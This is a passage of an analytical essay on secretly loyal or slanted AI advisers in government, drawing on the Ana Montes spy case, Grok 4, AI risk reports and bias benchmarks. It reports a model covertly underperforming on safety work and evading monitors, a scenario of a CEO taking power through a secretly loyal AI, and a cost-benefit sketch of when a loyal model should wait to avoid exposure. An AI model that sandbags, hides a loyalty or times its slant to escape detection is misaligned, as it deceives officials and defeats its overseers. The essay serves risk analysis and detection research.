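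The participants usually had one adviser and little to lose. A minister has staff, rivals and opposition politicians who will point out some of what the model's advice omits, and probably thinks harder about a war than most people do about choosing an e-book. But participants had time to consider a single question, while a minister may have to settle 40 in a day.

The slants in these experiments were also cruder than a carefully planted one would be. Fisher's chatbots leaned the same way throughout, and the assistant that completed people's sentences favoured one side on every topic. An adviser that tilted only one page in 50 would be harder to notice but would have fewer chances to change anyone's mind. The experiments don't show how much influence such an adviser would still have.

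Researchers could test whether slanted advice changes decisions by having experienced officials or retired officers run a simulated ministry for several weeks. Everyone would receive the same facts, but for half of them the assistant would favour one faction on close calls. The researchers could then compare promotions and budgets between the groups, and ask participants at the end whether they had suspected the assistant. Such experiments may be rare partly because they require deceiving people who are expensive to recruit and likely to object to the deception.

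## Has anything like this happened?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an AI system advising a government carried a planted slant. The closest human precedent is an analyst who assessed Cuba for the US military while spying for Cuba. Among AI systems, one chatbot looked up its owner's opinions before answering some political questions. One leading model did worse work on safety research than on other research, and its output did not disclose the difference. Each case lacks an essential feature of a slant planted in AI advice, but together they give some idea of how one might be discovered.

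### The analyst who worked for Cuba

Ana Montes spent 16 years as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the US defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, while she was a paralegal at the Justice Department, and she joined the DIA the next year. She worked on El Salvador and Nicaragua before she began covering Cuba in 1993. She considered US policy in Latin America immoral and said she would have refused any payment for spying.

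The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's 2005 review of how the government handled the Montes case describes her career. Supervisors gave her their toughest problems, policymakers praised her papers, and George Tenet, then deputy director of central intelligence, presented her with one of the intelligence community's highest awards. She briefed senior American and foreign officials, and many people in the Defense Department thought of her as "Ms. Cuba". An official who wanted to know how dangerous Cuba was could easily have asked her, without knowing that she was on Cuba's side.

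Montes's work for Cuba was mostly ordinary espionage. She memorised classified material at her desk and passed it on over restaurant meals in the Washington area, usually every two or three weeks. It is much less clear whether she also slanted her analysis.

The Washington Times (2003) quoted a senior DIA official as saying that the government was checking every product Montes had helped to write for signs of slant. Agency officials had for years described the DIA's analysis of Cuba as biased toward making Havana look harmless. Montes denied slanting anything.

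Michelle Van Cleave, who oversaw the official damage assessment as head of US counterintelligence, was more definite. She told a House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing, published as *Cuba's Global Network of Terrorism, Intelligence, and Warfare* (2012), that Montes influenced estimates about Cuba in conversations with colleagues. She gave no example, and the assessment was still highly classified. The Inspector General's review is mainly about how the government could have caught Montes sooner, and its public text, much of it blacked out, doesn't establish whether she influenced the estimates. A member of Congress had asked, in The Hill's *Investigating a Dangerous Spy*, how much influence she had on the final reports that policymakers read, and there is still no public answer.

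A slant would be hard to establish even with every document. According to the review, Montes tried not to say or write anything at work that the available intelligence couldn't support. She did this partly to avoid suspicion, but an honest analyst would follow the same rule. Any slant would therefore have been in what she selected and stressed.

Montes's conclusions might also have been right. Cuba's Soviet and Russian support shrank after 1991, and an analyst with no sympathy for Fidel Castro could reasonably have judged the country less dangerous. Montes sincerely believed that Cuba was no threat to the United States. If she wrote that in a paper, she was both serving her handlers and giving her honest opinion.

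She may also have affected assessments she had no part in. Gertz (2006), in *Cuban Spy Damage*, quotes unclassified portions of the damage assessment that describe her as a "feedback loop" for the Cubans. Because she could tell Havana what American agencies didn't know, she could have helped it plan deceptions around those gaps. An honest analyst might then have reached a slanted conclusion from planted evidence.

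The Center for a Free Cuba, an advocacy group, contends that her claim that Cuba posed no threat was still circulating in government a decade after her arrest, and that people used it in 2013 to argue for taking Cuba off the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. That could be an example of one slanted briefing becoming the source for the next. But plenty of people thought Cuba harmless for their own reasons, and the group has an interest in tracing that view to a spy.

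### How her colleagues explained her

Montes tried to keep her politics to herself at work, but many colleagues knew her views on Nicaragua and Cuba. None seems to have considered those views extreme enough to worry about. One supervisor knew she leaned left and never questioned her loyalty. Another defended her attendance at outside discussion groups on Cuba, arguing that exposure to different ways of thinking makes a better analyst. But some analysts outside the Defense Department found her emotional and unyielding about Latin America.

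These were sensible reactions. Most of her fellow students and professors at Johns Hopkins had shared her opinion of US policy, and very few of them can have been spies. When a security investigator raised her loyalty in 1986, she said, correctly, that citizens had a right to criticise their government. If the DIA had treated dissent as a sign of treachery, it would have lost honest analysts and probably produced worse analysis. But her open opinions gave colleagues an innocent explanation for any slant in her work.

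One colleague did suspect Montes of trying to influence opinion. On 24 February 1996, Cuban fighters shot down two small aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group, killing four people. The day before, at a meeting Montes had arranged, US officials had debriefed a Washington think tank's delegation just back from Cuba. The day after the attack, a representative of the think tank told the press that the US government shared the blame. The colleague suspected that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated all this, with Montes's help, to sway the American public.

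The colleague reported his concerns that April. A DIA agent interviewed Montes in November, and other officials who knew about the meeting confirmed her account. The agent couldn't substantiate the allegations. Her next routine security review raised no concerns either, and she had already beaten a polygraph. The colleague was right to suspect her, but his only evidence was a pattern of events that each had an ordinary explanation.

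### What gave her away

Leaks led to Montes's capture. Counterintelligence officers noticed anomalies in overseas reports that suggested American secrets were reaching Cuba. By 1998 the FBI was looking for an unknown Cuban agent, and one early theory was that the agent worked at the CIA. The investigators' profile included travel to the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay, and in the autumn of 2000 DIA agents persuaded the FBI that Montes fitted it.

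The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001. The DIA didn't want her involved in choosing bombing targets in Afghanistan, and suddenly excluding her from that work might have alerted her. One defence counterintelligence official told the Inspector General's staff that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky."

A planted model could avoid nearly everything that exposed Montes. It would not need to meet handlers or travel to naval bases, and if it only slanted its advice, it would send no secrets abroad. In other respects, a model is easier to investigate than Montes was, because a tester can ask it the same question a thousand times, changing only who stands to gain. A widely used model could also advise on Cuba, naval procurement and promotions at the same time, whereas Montes was one analyst with one area of expertise.

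### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

The chatbot case became public within days of xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025. Users noticed that when they asked Grok for its opinion on a contentious subject, it sometimes began by searching for what Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had said about it. The programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. The steps it displayed included a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran more searches and wrote a long comparison.

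Willison also examined the model's standing instructions. They included a direction to find sources representing all sides of a controversy, and none to consult Musk. He thought the behaviour was probably unintended, and arose because the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation, saying the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion of its own, and had looked for the views of Musk or xAI to align itself with the company. xAI then added and published an instruction that answers should come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

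That explanation is plausible, but outsiders couldn't check it. Only xAI knew what its training had rewarded, and someone could have encouraged deference to Musk at an earlier stage without it showing in the standing instructions. The company's record also made people suspicious. In February 2025, users had found an instruction telling an earlier version of Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change.

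The February instruction is probably the closest known case to a planted slant in a deployed model. Somebody wrote it deliberately, it favoured two named people, and users were not told about it. But it was barely concealed, because users could get the model to repeat its instructions. It was also in a chatbot for the general public, not a system built to advise a government.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions the July behaviour, without naming Grok, alongside loyalties that researchers had installed on purpose. The comparison is fair as to the result, because an identifiable person had a special influence on political answers and the company hadn't disclosed it. But the July case lacked intent, and it lacked stealth, since the model displayed its search to anyone who looked. It is also unclear how much Musk gained. A model might read his posts and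 still give answers that contradict his views, and the displayed searches don't show how its answers would have differed without them.

Changing the instructions was a reasonable fix, but it did not change the model's weights. If training had biased the model toward Musk's positions, that bias could have remained after the model stopped looking them up, and users would no longer have seen the searches that had alerted them. There is no evidence that Grok consulted Musk's views when Trump questioned it about Venezuela that December, but anyone relying on the answer would have had to trust that it hadn't or inspect its searches.

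### Worse work on safety research

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI described a tilt that was much harder to see. Staff had noticed its GPT-6 Astra model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles during some safety research. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research into making models more capable. Astra didn't disclose that it was doing worse work.

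Astra therefore completed over a third fewer items under the safety description. But it failed 90% of items under that description and 84% under the other, so a supervisor could hardly have detected the difference from any single item. By conventional statistical standards, a tester would need nearly 500 independent items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. A ministry could take decades to make that many comparable promotions. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

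In this respect, Astra's underperformance is a better analogy for covert slant than Grok's searches are. It consisted of many small failures that looked ordinary, and their direction became visible only when OpenAI added them up. But the tasks were coding, not briefings, no faction benefited, and nobody has found any sign that someone planted the tendency. The drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks.

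OpenAI could measure the gap but did not find its exact cause, even with access to the weights, the training data and the earlier versions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had shown essentially no gap. Astra's grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards a model for good results. A ministry that caught its assistant favouring the transport minister would have much less information for tracing the cause.

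The finding also shows that a model in public use was able to do worse work depending on what the work was for, keep quiet about it, and get most of it past the monitors. Astra's behaviour falls well short of a sophisticated secret loyalty, since it didn't involve serving anyone, but the same abilities would be useful to a beneficiary who managed to plant one.

### Why there may be no case to report

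None of these cases came to light because an official recognised slanted advice. Montes was leaking secrets, Grok displayed its searches, and OpenAI's staff were specialists watching a model do their own kind of work. There might be no such clues to a careful slant in a ministry's briefings.

How reassuring the lack of known cases is depends on how likely a planted slant would be to become public. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody has planted one in the government's systems. If there was an 80% chance that such a slant would have become public by now, the lack of a known case should lower the official's estimate to about 5%. If that chance was only 5%, the estimate should fall only slightly, to about 19%.

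The lower probability seems more realistic for a well-made slant, partly because there has been little time to discover one. Montes went undetected at the DIA for 16 years, while the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has been open for only one year. A government that did find a slant might also keep it secret to protect an investigation or avoid embarrassment. Van Cleave told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that Montes and two other known Cuban spies were only the latest that officials had been able to discuss publicly, and that there was no reason to think they were the last.

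Reassuring test results don't settle whether a model has a covert slant, because capable models can often detect tests. The news site Transformer reported that Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its tests of Astra somewhat useless.

Visible evidence like that which exposed Grok may also become rarer. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, though mostly in tests that instructed them to try. It saw no evidence that they were hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and overall it found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

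The absence of known cases is stronger evidence against crude or widespread planting than against subtle or rare planting. A model that praised one minister in every answer would probably have made the news by now. If 50 systems had a planted slant and each had an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that all 50 would have stayed hidden would be about 8%. The chance would be about 60% for ten systems and 95% for one. These figures probably overstate the evidence against widespread planting, because systems that the same people had tampered with in the same way would tend to stay hidden together.

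## How much power could such slant give a faction?

With no confirmed case to study, nobody has measured how much power a faction could gain from slanted advice. A rough calculation can at least show what the answer depends on. The number of decisions that a slant changes in a year is about

briefings × share that affect the beneficiary × share of those that are close calls × change in probability.

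Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government's AI assistant writes 10,000 briefings a year, each leading to a decision. If 5% of those decisions affect the favoured faction, and 10% of that 5% are close calls, there are 50 such close calls a year. If the slant raises the chance of a favourable decision by 10 percentage points in each, it changes five decisions a year on average.

The model needs to slant only 50 pages, or one in 200, to get this result. Without the slant, the beneficiary would have won about 25 of the 50 close decisions, and with it about 30. Nobody, including the beneficiary, could tell which five decisions the slant had changed. The beneficiary can't count on any particular decision, since a general whose chances have risen from 50% to 60% will still be passed over 40% of the time.

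The result depends heavily on the inputs. If 1% of briefings affect the beneficiary, 5% of those are close calls and the slant shifts the probability by 5 points, it changes one decision every four years. With 10%, 20% and 20 points, it changes 40 a year. The shift in probability is probably the least certain input, because experiments on the public have found both larger and smaller effects and none has tested officials. The share of close calls may be well above 10% near the top of a government, where staff have already settled the easy questions. The formula also omits anything the assistant keeps from reaching the minister.

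### Which five decisions?

Five senior appointments might change a government, because appointees stay for years and make decisions of their own, whereas five decisions about which contractor repaints a barracks would give a faction almost nothing. In the earlier example of an enemy adviser, command of the capital's garrison was worth as much to the faction as 50 routine promotions. A 10-point shift in that one decision is therefore worth as much as the same shift in all 50 promotions, and it requires one slanted page instead of 50.

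Slanted advice about budgets is usually less dangerous, because rival departments fight over budgets every year and a cut made one year can be reversed the next. But cancelling an aircraft programme is hard to undo once the engineers have found other jobs.

A decision not to investigate can protect a faction for a long time, because nobody gathers the evidence that would show the decision was wrong. If the minister had closed the inquiry into General Haas's contracts before the inspector reported, a later minister might have had no findings to read.

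Decisions about overseeing AI could have a disproportionate effect, such as whether to renew the assistant's contract, pay for an outside audit or let inspectors read its logs. A slanted model that sways one of these decisions may have several more years to sway others.

A faction may want only a single decision on the use of force, and nobody can reverse that decision afterwards. But a leader is likely to hear from more people on this kind of decision than on any other, so a 10-point shift may be harder to achieve.

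### One adviser for a whole committee

Many important decisions are made by groups. Take a committee of nine in which each member is equally likely to vote for or against the beneficiary, independently of the others. The beneficiary wins half the time. If all nine use the same slanted assistant, and it moves each of them from 50% to 55%, the chance of at least five favourable votes is

Σ C(9,k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9,

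where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. That comes to about 62%, so a 5-point shift in each member has become a 12-point shift in the result.

| What the faction achieves | Chance of winning the vote |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Moves one member from 50% to 55% | 51% |
| Moves all nine members from 50% to 55% | 62% |
| Controls one member's vote completely | 64% |

Slightly influencing every member of a committee gives a faction nearly as much power as controlling one member's vote. Committees are supposed to protect against poor judgement partly because their members make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. Mistakes encouraged by a shared adviser don't cancel out, because they all favour the same side. The effect grows with the size of the group. In an assembly of 101 independent members, the same slight influence on each would raise the faction's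 chance of winning a vote from 50% to about 84%.

Real members rarely vote independently. If eight of the nine always followed the chair, a 5-point nudge would change the chance of a majority by only 5 points. Nudges also achieve less for an unpopular cause. Raising each member's chance of voting for it from 30% to 35% raises the chance of a majority from 10% to 17%, but raising each member's chance from 10% to 15% leaves the chance of a majority below 1%.

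Officials who doubted a human spy like Ana Montes could ask another analyst, but the same model may advise all nine members of the committee, the staff who write their papers and the critics who prepare the other side's case. Its copies lean the same way without needing to communicate, because they have the same weights.

A spy also has advantages over a slanted model. A spy can take the initiative, while a model that only answers questions can't act until somebody asks it something. Catching one spy may also leave others in place, whereas proof of a planted slant in one ministry would make every office that uses the same model suspicious at once.

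### How gains build on one another

A faction that wins appointments needs less help from the model afterwards. On the committee of nine, if the model's advice has no slant and each other member still has a 50% chance of voting with the faction, one reliable supporter gives the faction a 64% chance of winning any vote. Two supporters raise that to 77%, and three raise it to 89%. If the committee also chooses its own new members, an early advantage could become permanent.

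Gains can also shrink over time. A rival who has lost three promotions in a row will lobby harder for the fourth, and an appointee who does the job badly embarrasses the people behind the appointment. Suppose the slant changes five decisions in its first year. Over ten years, the total would be 50 if the yearly number stayed constant, about 80 if earlier successes raised it by 10% each year, and about 33 if resistance cut it by 10% each year. Which is most realistic probably depends on what share of the decisions concern personnel and oversight, where winning makes it easier to win again.

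### A quiet takeover

The most extreme account of what a secretly loyal model could achieve is *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by Alex Kastner that the AI Futures Project published in October 2025. Kastner borrows the timetable and the fictional company, OpenBrain, from *AI 2027*, the forecasting group's widely read story about rapid AI progress.

In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. His AI model, Agent-3, already does most of the company's research, and he has a version that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. He gets a few employees to give him extra access by claiming to be investigating spies, and copies of Agent-3 then train its successor to be secretly loyal to him. The government does step in, setting up an oversight committee and ending his special privileges, but the model that the committee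 supervises is still loyal to him.

The next part of the scenario closely resembles slanted advice. When some members of the committee consider seizing more power for themselves, Agent-4 talks them out of it by pointing out and exaggerating the risks. A still more capable successor, Agent-5, influences the committee, and together they persuade the government to merge all American AI computing into one project, which removes the rival models. Agent-5 writes speeches and gives career advice for everyone ambitious, but it gives better help to the chief executive and his allies and occasionally sabotages his opponents. It also adjusts social media to favour him. An ally wins the presidency in 2028 and makes the chief executive a special adviser. The chief executive gradually replaces the president's other advisers with loyalists, until he holds the real power and the president is a figurehead.

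Kastner calls this one of a few plausible stories that seem about equally likely. It assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check those goals, that one company is well ahead of the rest, and that its chief executive wants to rule. The group's members put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided AI systems don't take over themselves. Those guesses cover every method, including force, so they don't measure what quiet influence alone could do. Even in this scenario, the model has planted backdoors that the chief executive could use to control the military's autonomous weapons if persuasion failed.

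### Could quiet influence raise the odds tenfold?

In a LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project post, a commenter doubted that such subtle manipulation would make much difference. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that an AI without wildly superhuman political skill could hardly raise the chief executive's odds of becoming dictator more than tenfold. The commenter thought those odds were so low to begin with that even a tenfold increase wouldn't make success likely.

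The effect depends heavily on the starting probability. Multiplying the odds by ten raises a 0.1% chance to about 1%, a 1% chance to about 9%, and a 10% chance to about 53%. But the commenter replied that a 10% chance of a chief executive becoming dictator without a loyal model would be alarming enough by itself, and the secret loyalty would be a distraction.

The commenter compared a loyal AI to TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The AI's subtle actions might not be much better coordinated than what TikTok could have done a few years earlier, and the commenter didn't think TikTok could ever have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power. Many people push hard for their own candidates, and those who were losing would notice something was wrong.

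One reply was that Agent-5 would not need to be vastly better than humans at politics, because it is "a collective of millions". A million robots with merely expert skill might defeat the US Army, though a single robot would need extraordinary skill. Kastner tentatively argued that an AI with the political skill of the best humans, very good information about what everyone wants and knows, and coordinated influence over all of them would already have a good chance of bringing about the story's events. Kastner added that the chief executive starts out powerful and respected, and might have risen some way without help.

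Another participant objected that nobody had explained how an AI gets from nudging large groups to making particular individuals do particular things. Advice to officials is part of the answer, because it reaches the individuals who decide. Another commenter suggested that a model wouldn't need to be exceptionally good at conversation if it could bias the experiments an AI company relied on to make decisions. They also thought events like the 2023 fight over OpenAI's leadership, when the board dismissed its chief executive and reinstated him within days, could have gone another way.

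Each side is partly right. A faction that must win five decisions in a row, with a 25% chance of each, has about one chance in 1,000 of winning them all. If slanted advice raises each chance to 35%, the overall chance rises more than fivefold, to about one in 190. Small shifts can therefore compound to nearly the commenter's limit, but the faction will still almost certainly fail. If a faction needs only two decisions and has a 50% chance of each, the same 10-point shift raises its overall chance from 25% to 36%. That is a much smaller multiple, but a gain of 11 percentage points, compared with less than half a point in the first case. Slanted advice is most useful to people who are already close to what they want, which supports Kastner's remark about the chief executive's starting position.

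Readers pointed out that Agent-5 in *AI 2027* is wildly superhuman at politics, and the commenter accepted that manipulation by such a model would probably succeed. The two sides still disagreed about whether millions of copies of a model with ordinary political brilliance would be enough. The commenter's doubt seems well founded for the models governments use today, at least about dictatorship, but it is much less reassuring about smaller aims. The transport minister, who wants a promotion, may have had an even chance of getting it anyway, so a slight influence might be enough.

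### What Anthropic's risk reports conclude

Anthropic's reports on its Claude models assess a similar danger, "decision sabotage within major governments", in which a model influences what a government does by shaping the information and ideas that reach important decision-makers. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 leaves out threats in which people's deliberate harmful actions play a central role, so it mainly covers a model that acts for its own ends, not one that serves a faction. The slanted briefings might look much the same in either case.

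*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first exercise of this kind, included this danger and put the overall risk of sabotage at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report and the later one on Opus 4.6. It lists governments among nine routes to catastrophe in the pilot (METR, 2025) and among eight in the later report (METR, 2026). According to both reviews, Anthropic's case relies on a few general claims about the model as well as on safeguards specific to each route.

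Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the fullest account. The company thought that use of its models within AI developers posed the most risk, and that governments accounted for a large majority of the rest. It gave three reasons for thinking the risk from governments was small and rated the strength of each.

| Reason | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| The model shows no consistent tendency to sabotage decisions | Strong |
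| Governments adopt new technology cautiously and limit what it can do | Moderate |
| Officials would have a fairly good chance of noticing visible reasoning or inexplicable recommendations | Weak |

The strong rating assumes that a model would have to act often, in many different contexts, to influence key decisions, and that Anthropic would expect to have seen any such tendency. That is reasonable for a model pursuing broad power of its own, but less convincing for a slant that serves one faction, because in the estimate above the model slants only one page in 200. Anthropic's evidence on government settings was also thin, since it came from what the company called "a few very lightweight assessments".

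Anthropic briefly considered whether an adversary could have planted backdoors in its models. It knew of no successful attack and thought one unlikely to succeed, but it couldn't fully rule them out. The company sees little of how governments use its models, which makes it hard to build realistic tests. It also reported anecdotally that its models tend to be more favourable towards Anthropic and its leaders than towards other leading developers. It didn't consider this a tendency towards sabotage, and there is no suggestion that anyone planted it. But such a mild preference could matter in a close choice between two AI suppliers.

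Later events have probably undermined the moderate rating most. Anthropic argued that governments were cautious and that AI models lacked a reputation for high reliability. By September, more than half of the Pentagon's personnel had used its AI platform. Anthropic had also said its argument would be in doubt if credible evidence showed that a major government using Claude relied on any language model so much that it heavily influenced high-stakes decisions. Claude's reported role in the Maven targeting system during the war with Iran comes close to meeting that condition, although outsiders don't know how much it affected commanders' choice of targets.

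In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The incidents were break-ins to outside computer systems, so they are only indirect evidence about advice. Anthropic also assessed deliberately engineered misalignment separately that month and rated that risk low, reasoning that an attacker would struggle to evade its monitoring and probably wouldn't want a catastrophe. The second reason doesn't apply to a minister who wants a promotion, since a slanted briefing could succeed completely without causing a catastrophe.

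### What limits the gains

Rival advisers are probably the most important limit on this power. If other sources halve the effect of the slant, the estimate falls from five decisions a year to two and a half. If only five members of the nine-person committee use the slanted assistant and the other four use an unslanted one, the beneficiary's chance of winning falls from 62% to about 57%. If those four use a model that is equally slanted the other way, the chance falls to about 51%. Two factions with planted models could largely cancel out each other's influence, but the government would still get bad advice from both.

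Most governments also require more than one approval, which protects against slant much better when the approving bodies have separate advisers. Suppose an appointment needs the agreement of a minister, a cabinet committee and a parliament, each with a 50% chance of saying yes. If slanted advice raises only the minister's chance to 60%, the chance of the appointment rises from 12.5% to 15%. If all three rely on the same assistant and it raises each one's chance to 60%, the chance of the appointment rises to nearly 22%.

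Slow procedures give opponents time to organise, and an election may remove the decision-maker before the faction has made its gains. But slow procedures also protect gains already made. If General Haas gets a three-year term, for example, it may take a scandal to remove the general early.

Voters and journalists will find out about some failures however slanted the briefings are, for example if exercises under a favoured commander go badly or a new railway line floods. This limits how bad a candidate or policy the model can support for long. It offers little protection when the favoured option is about as good as the alternative, as is often the case in close decisions.

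### Why a loyal model might wait

In the 2026 essay mentioned earlier, Banerjee expects a secretly loyal AI to behave well until it has enough leverage to entrench its beneficiary, probably once AI systems can train their own successors. Banerjee also considers superhuman persuasion, described as speculative, and control of robots, which may take much longer. On this view, an AI that slanted a budget paper today would be taking a foolish risk.

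The estimate gives a way to test that argument. Each slanted page changes a tenth of a decision on average. If each page also carries a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the model, the slant is worthwhile only when the model's future influence is worth less than 100 decisions (0.1 ÷ 0.001). Slanting the page is therefore worthwhile for a model that is likely to change five decisions a year for the next five years, since it has only 25 to lose. It is not worthwhile for a model that is likely to help build its successors and, through them, advise a whole government for decades, because that influence would be worth more than 100 decisions.

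Waiting is also risky. If there is a 30% chance each year that the supplier replaces the model or that further training removes the loyalty, the loyalty has about a one in three chance of surviving three years. An opportunity three years away must then be worth roughly three times as much as the present one to justify waiting. Developers release new models so often that the chance of survival may be even lower, unless somebody inside the company can plant the loyalty again.

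Banerjee's argument therefore applies best to the beneficiaries Banerjee worries about most, such as the head of an AI company or a state with people inside one. It is a poor fit for a minister who will be gone after the next election or a contractor whose contract is soon up for renewal, because they would want the model to act now and would probably accept a higher risk of exposure for a smaller gain.

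A beneficiary who does wait also cannot easily tell whether the attempt to plant loyalty in the model worked. A loyal model that is waiting to act gives the same honest briefings as one whose loyalty was erased by later training, or one that has learned to pursue its own goals. AI Futures Project notes that a chief executive taking power with a loyal AI would look basically identical, from the outside, to an AI using the chief executive and turning on him later. Kastner suggests that this might deter some people from trying.

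## Why is planted slant hard to tell from ordinary bias?

Suppose an auditor reads 200 of the morning pages about the two ministers and finds that the health minister's entry opened with bad news on 120 of them and the transport minister's on 80. The health ministry may have had a worse year, in which case an honest summary would show the same difference. Even if the auditor could show that the pages were unfair, the assistant might have become unfair without anyone intending it.

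Anyone who alleges a planted slant has to show that the advice consistently treats one actor differently, that neutral advice would not treat the actor this way, and that someone caused the departure on purpose. People who disagree about how hard bias is to detect are often talking about different claims on this list.

### How easy is a slant to find?

Banerjee and Aarne think evaluators can find broad ideological bias just by asking a model about politics repeatedly. They think the US government's main obstacle is a lack of staff and purchasing rules for doing this.

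Srivastav and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They asked larger models to identify the ten kinds of covert steering they had produced in small ones. When not told which kind to look for, GPT-5.4 missed 27% of the steering and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean replies. Half the replies in this test contained steering, whereas slanted briefings in a ministry would probably be rare. If 50 of 10,000 briefings were slanted, as in the earlier estimate, a model with those error rates would catch about 37 of them and wrongly flag 995 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged briefings would be slanted. Real slant might also be harder to spot, because the steering in the experiment was deliberately obvious.

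These positions are more compatible than they look, because Srivastav and colleagues tested whether a judge can recognise a single bad reply. An evaluator checking whether a model leans toward a party can average a thousand answers without knowing which were unfair. Averaging works well for a bias that affects most political answers, but it would probably miss a slant confined to the transport minister's interests, because a questionnaire about taxation, abortion and China doesn't cover that minister's career.

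Testers could ask about particular people instead. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that someone could plausibly make a model loyal to only a limited number of actors, though checking each one takes many questions in varied settings. Some researchers may not think the lesser beneficiaries are worth checking. In a post on AI integrity, Banerjee argues that a backdoor that makes a model mildly prefer a certain political actor isn't very dangerous, because it won't dramatically influence the world. That is reasonable for someone worried about an AI-assisted seizure of power, but a head of government choosing between two ministers has no reason to ignore smaller effects.

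### What would neutral advice look like?

Banerjee and Aarne accept that people disagree about what counts as neutral. They warn that assessments of bias can easily become politicised, and that developers who want to remove a bias have no agreed target.

Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, distinguish two standards for bias. A model is biased under the first if its picture of the world differs from reality, and under the second if it departs from an ideal, usually equal treatment of every group. Under the realistic standard, the morning page could open with more bad news about whichever minister had more failures, while under equal treatment it would have to open with bad news about each minister equally often. The auditor's count of 120 to 80 therefore shows bias under equal treatment, but the ministers' records must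 also be compared to tell whether it shows bias under the realistic standard.

Choi and colleagues judged models by how realistic their answers were, arguing that countries really do behave differently. They compared four models' answers with 722 records from the UN Security Council and found that, overall, the models leaned against China and Russia and toward the United States, Britain and France. How convincing this is depends on how they measured countries' real behavior.

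In one test, models chose which of two permanent members of the UN Security Council was more uncooperative or irresponsible. As a baseline, the researchers scored each country's votes on failed resolutions, giving half a point for a vote in favour, nothing for an abstention and minus one for a vote against, then adjusted for how often the country had proposed such resolutions. By this measure, China has the best record on maintaining peace and security, and the United States comes fourth out of five. On six of the council's eight functions, every model ranked China as less cooperative than its score implied, which the researchers counted as bias. Anyone who thinks a country can be right to oppose a bad resolution would reject both the baseline and the finding of bias.

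In another test, Choi and colleagues took UN Security Council resolutions that had passed, told four models that a veto had blocked each one, and asked who had probably cast it. Three of the models named Russia most often. The researchers treat this as bias because Russia hadn't voted against any of those resolutions. But Moscow has cast more vetoes than any other permanent member since the council began, so Russia is also a sensible guess.

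In one test, the models predicted how countries would vote on resolutions. This test has the firmest baseline because the real votes are on record. All four models overestimated how supportive the United States, Britain and France had been. Three of the four made the same mistake about China, so most of the lean against China disappears on this test. A faction accused of benefiting from a slant could find similar grounds to dispute almost any standard an auditor chose.

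### Where ordinary bias comes from

Models learn from text that covers some people more fully and more kindly than others. Venkit and colleagues, cited by Choi and colleagues, found that GPT-2, an early language model, wrote more negatively about nationalities with fewer internet users. A transport ministry with a busy press office could gain a similar advantage over a health ministry that rarely publishes, even if no one tampered with the model.

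Bias can also come from training on people's ratings of answers. According to Srivastav and colleagues, such training can make models more persuasive when they defend wrong claims and more likely to mirror users' beliefs. They also cite Williams and colleagues (2025) on unintended steering, where a model could respond properly to most users while subtly steering those who seemed vulnerable. A slant that appears only with certain people therefore does not prove that anyone designed it.

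An assistant that searches for information can also pick up the slant of what it finds. Russia's Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, has published millions of articles in a form that suits the programs AI companies use to collect text. Banerjee found no good evidence that training on these articles had changed any model. In a preliminary study, 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and the few references to Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions on subjects with little reliable coverage. This case is hard to classify because someone intended to mislead but no one altered the model. An obscure official's record also has little reliable coverage, so a faction might influence advice about it by publishing flattering articles.

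Developers' rules can accidentally help one side. A rule against repeating unproven allegations about named people is sensible, but it would keep the AI from telling the minister about the unfinished inquiry into General Haas's contracts.

Models may also refuse to discuss a subject when it concerns one side but not the other. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, asked seven models to analyse imaginary conflicts between pairs of countries, then swapped the aggressor and the victim. For countries in real conflict or tension, the Chinese model Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for one country but not the other in 22% of pairs. Two Qwen models were also much less even-handed in scenarios involving China than in others. The developer's safety rules, the models' training text or a deliberately planted slant might explain these results, and the scores alone can't show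 which.

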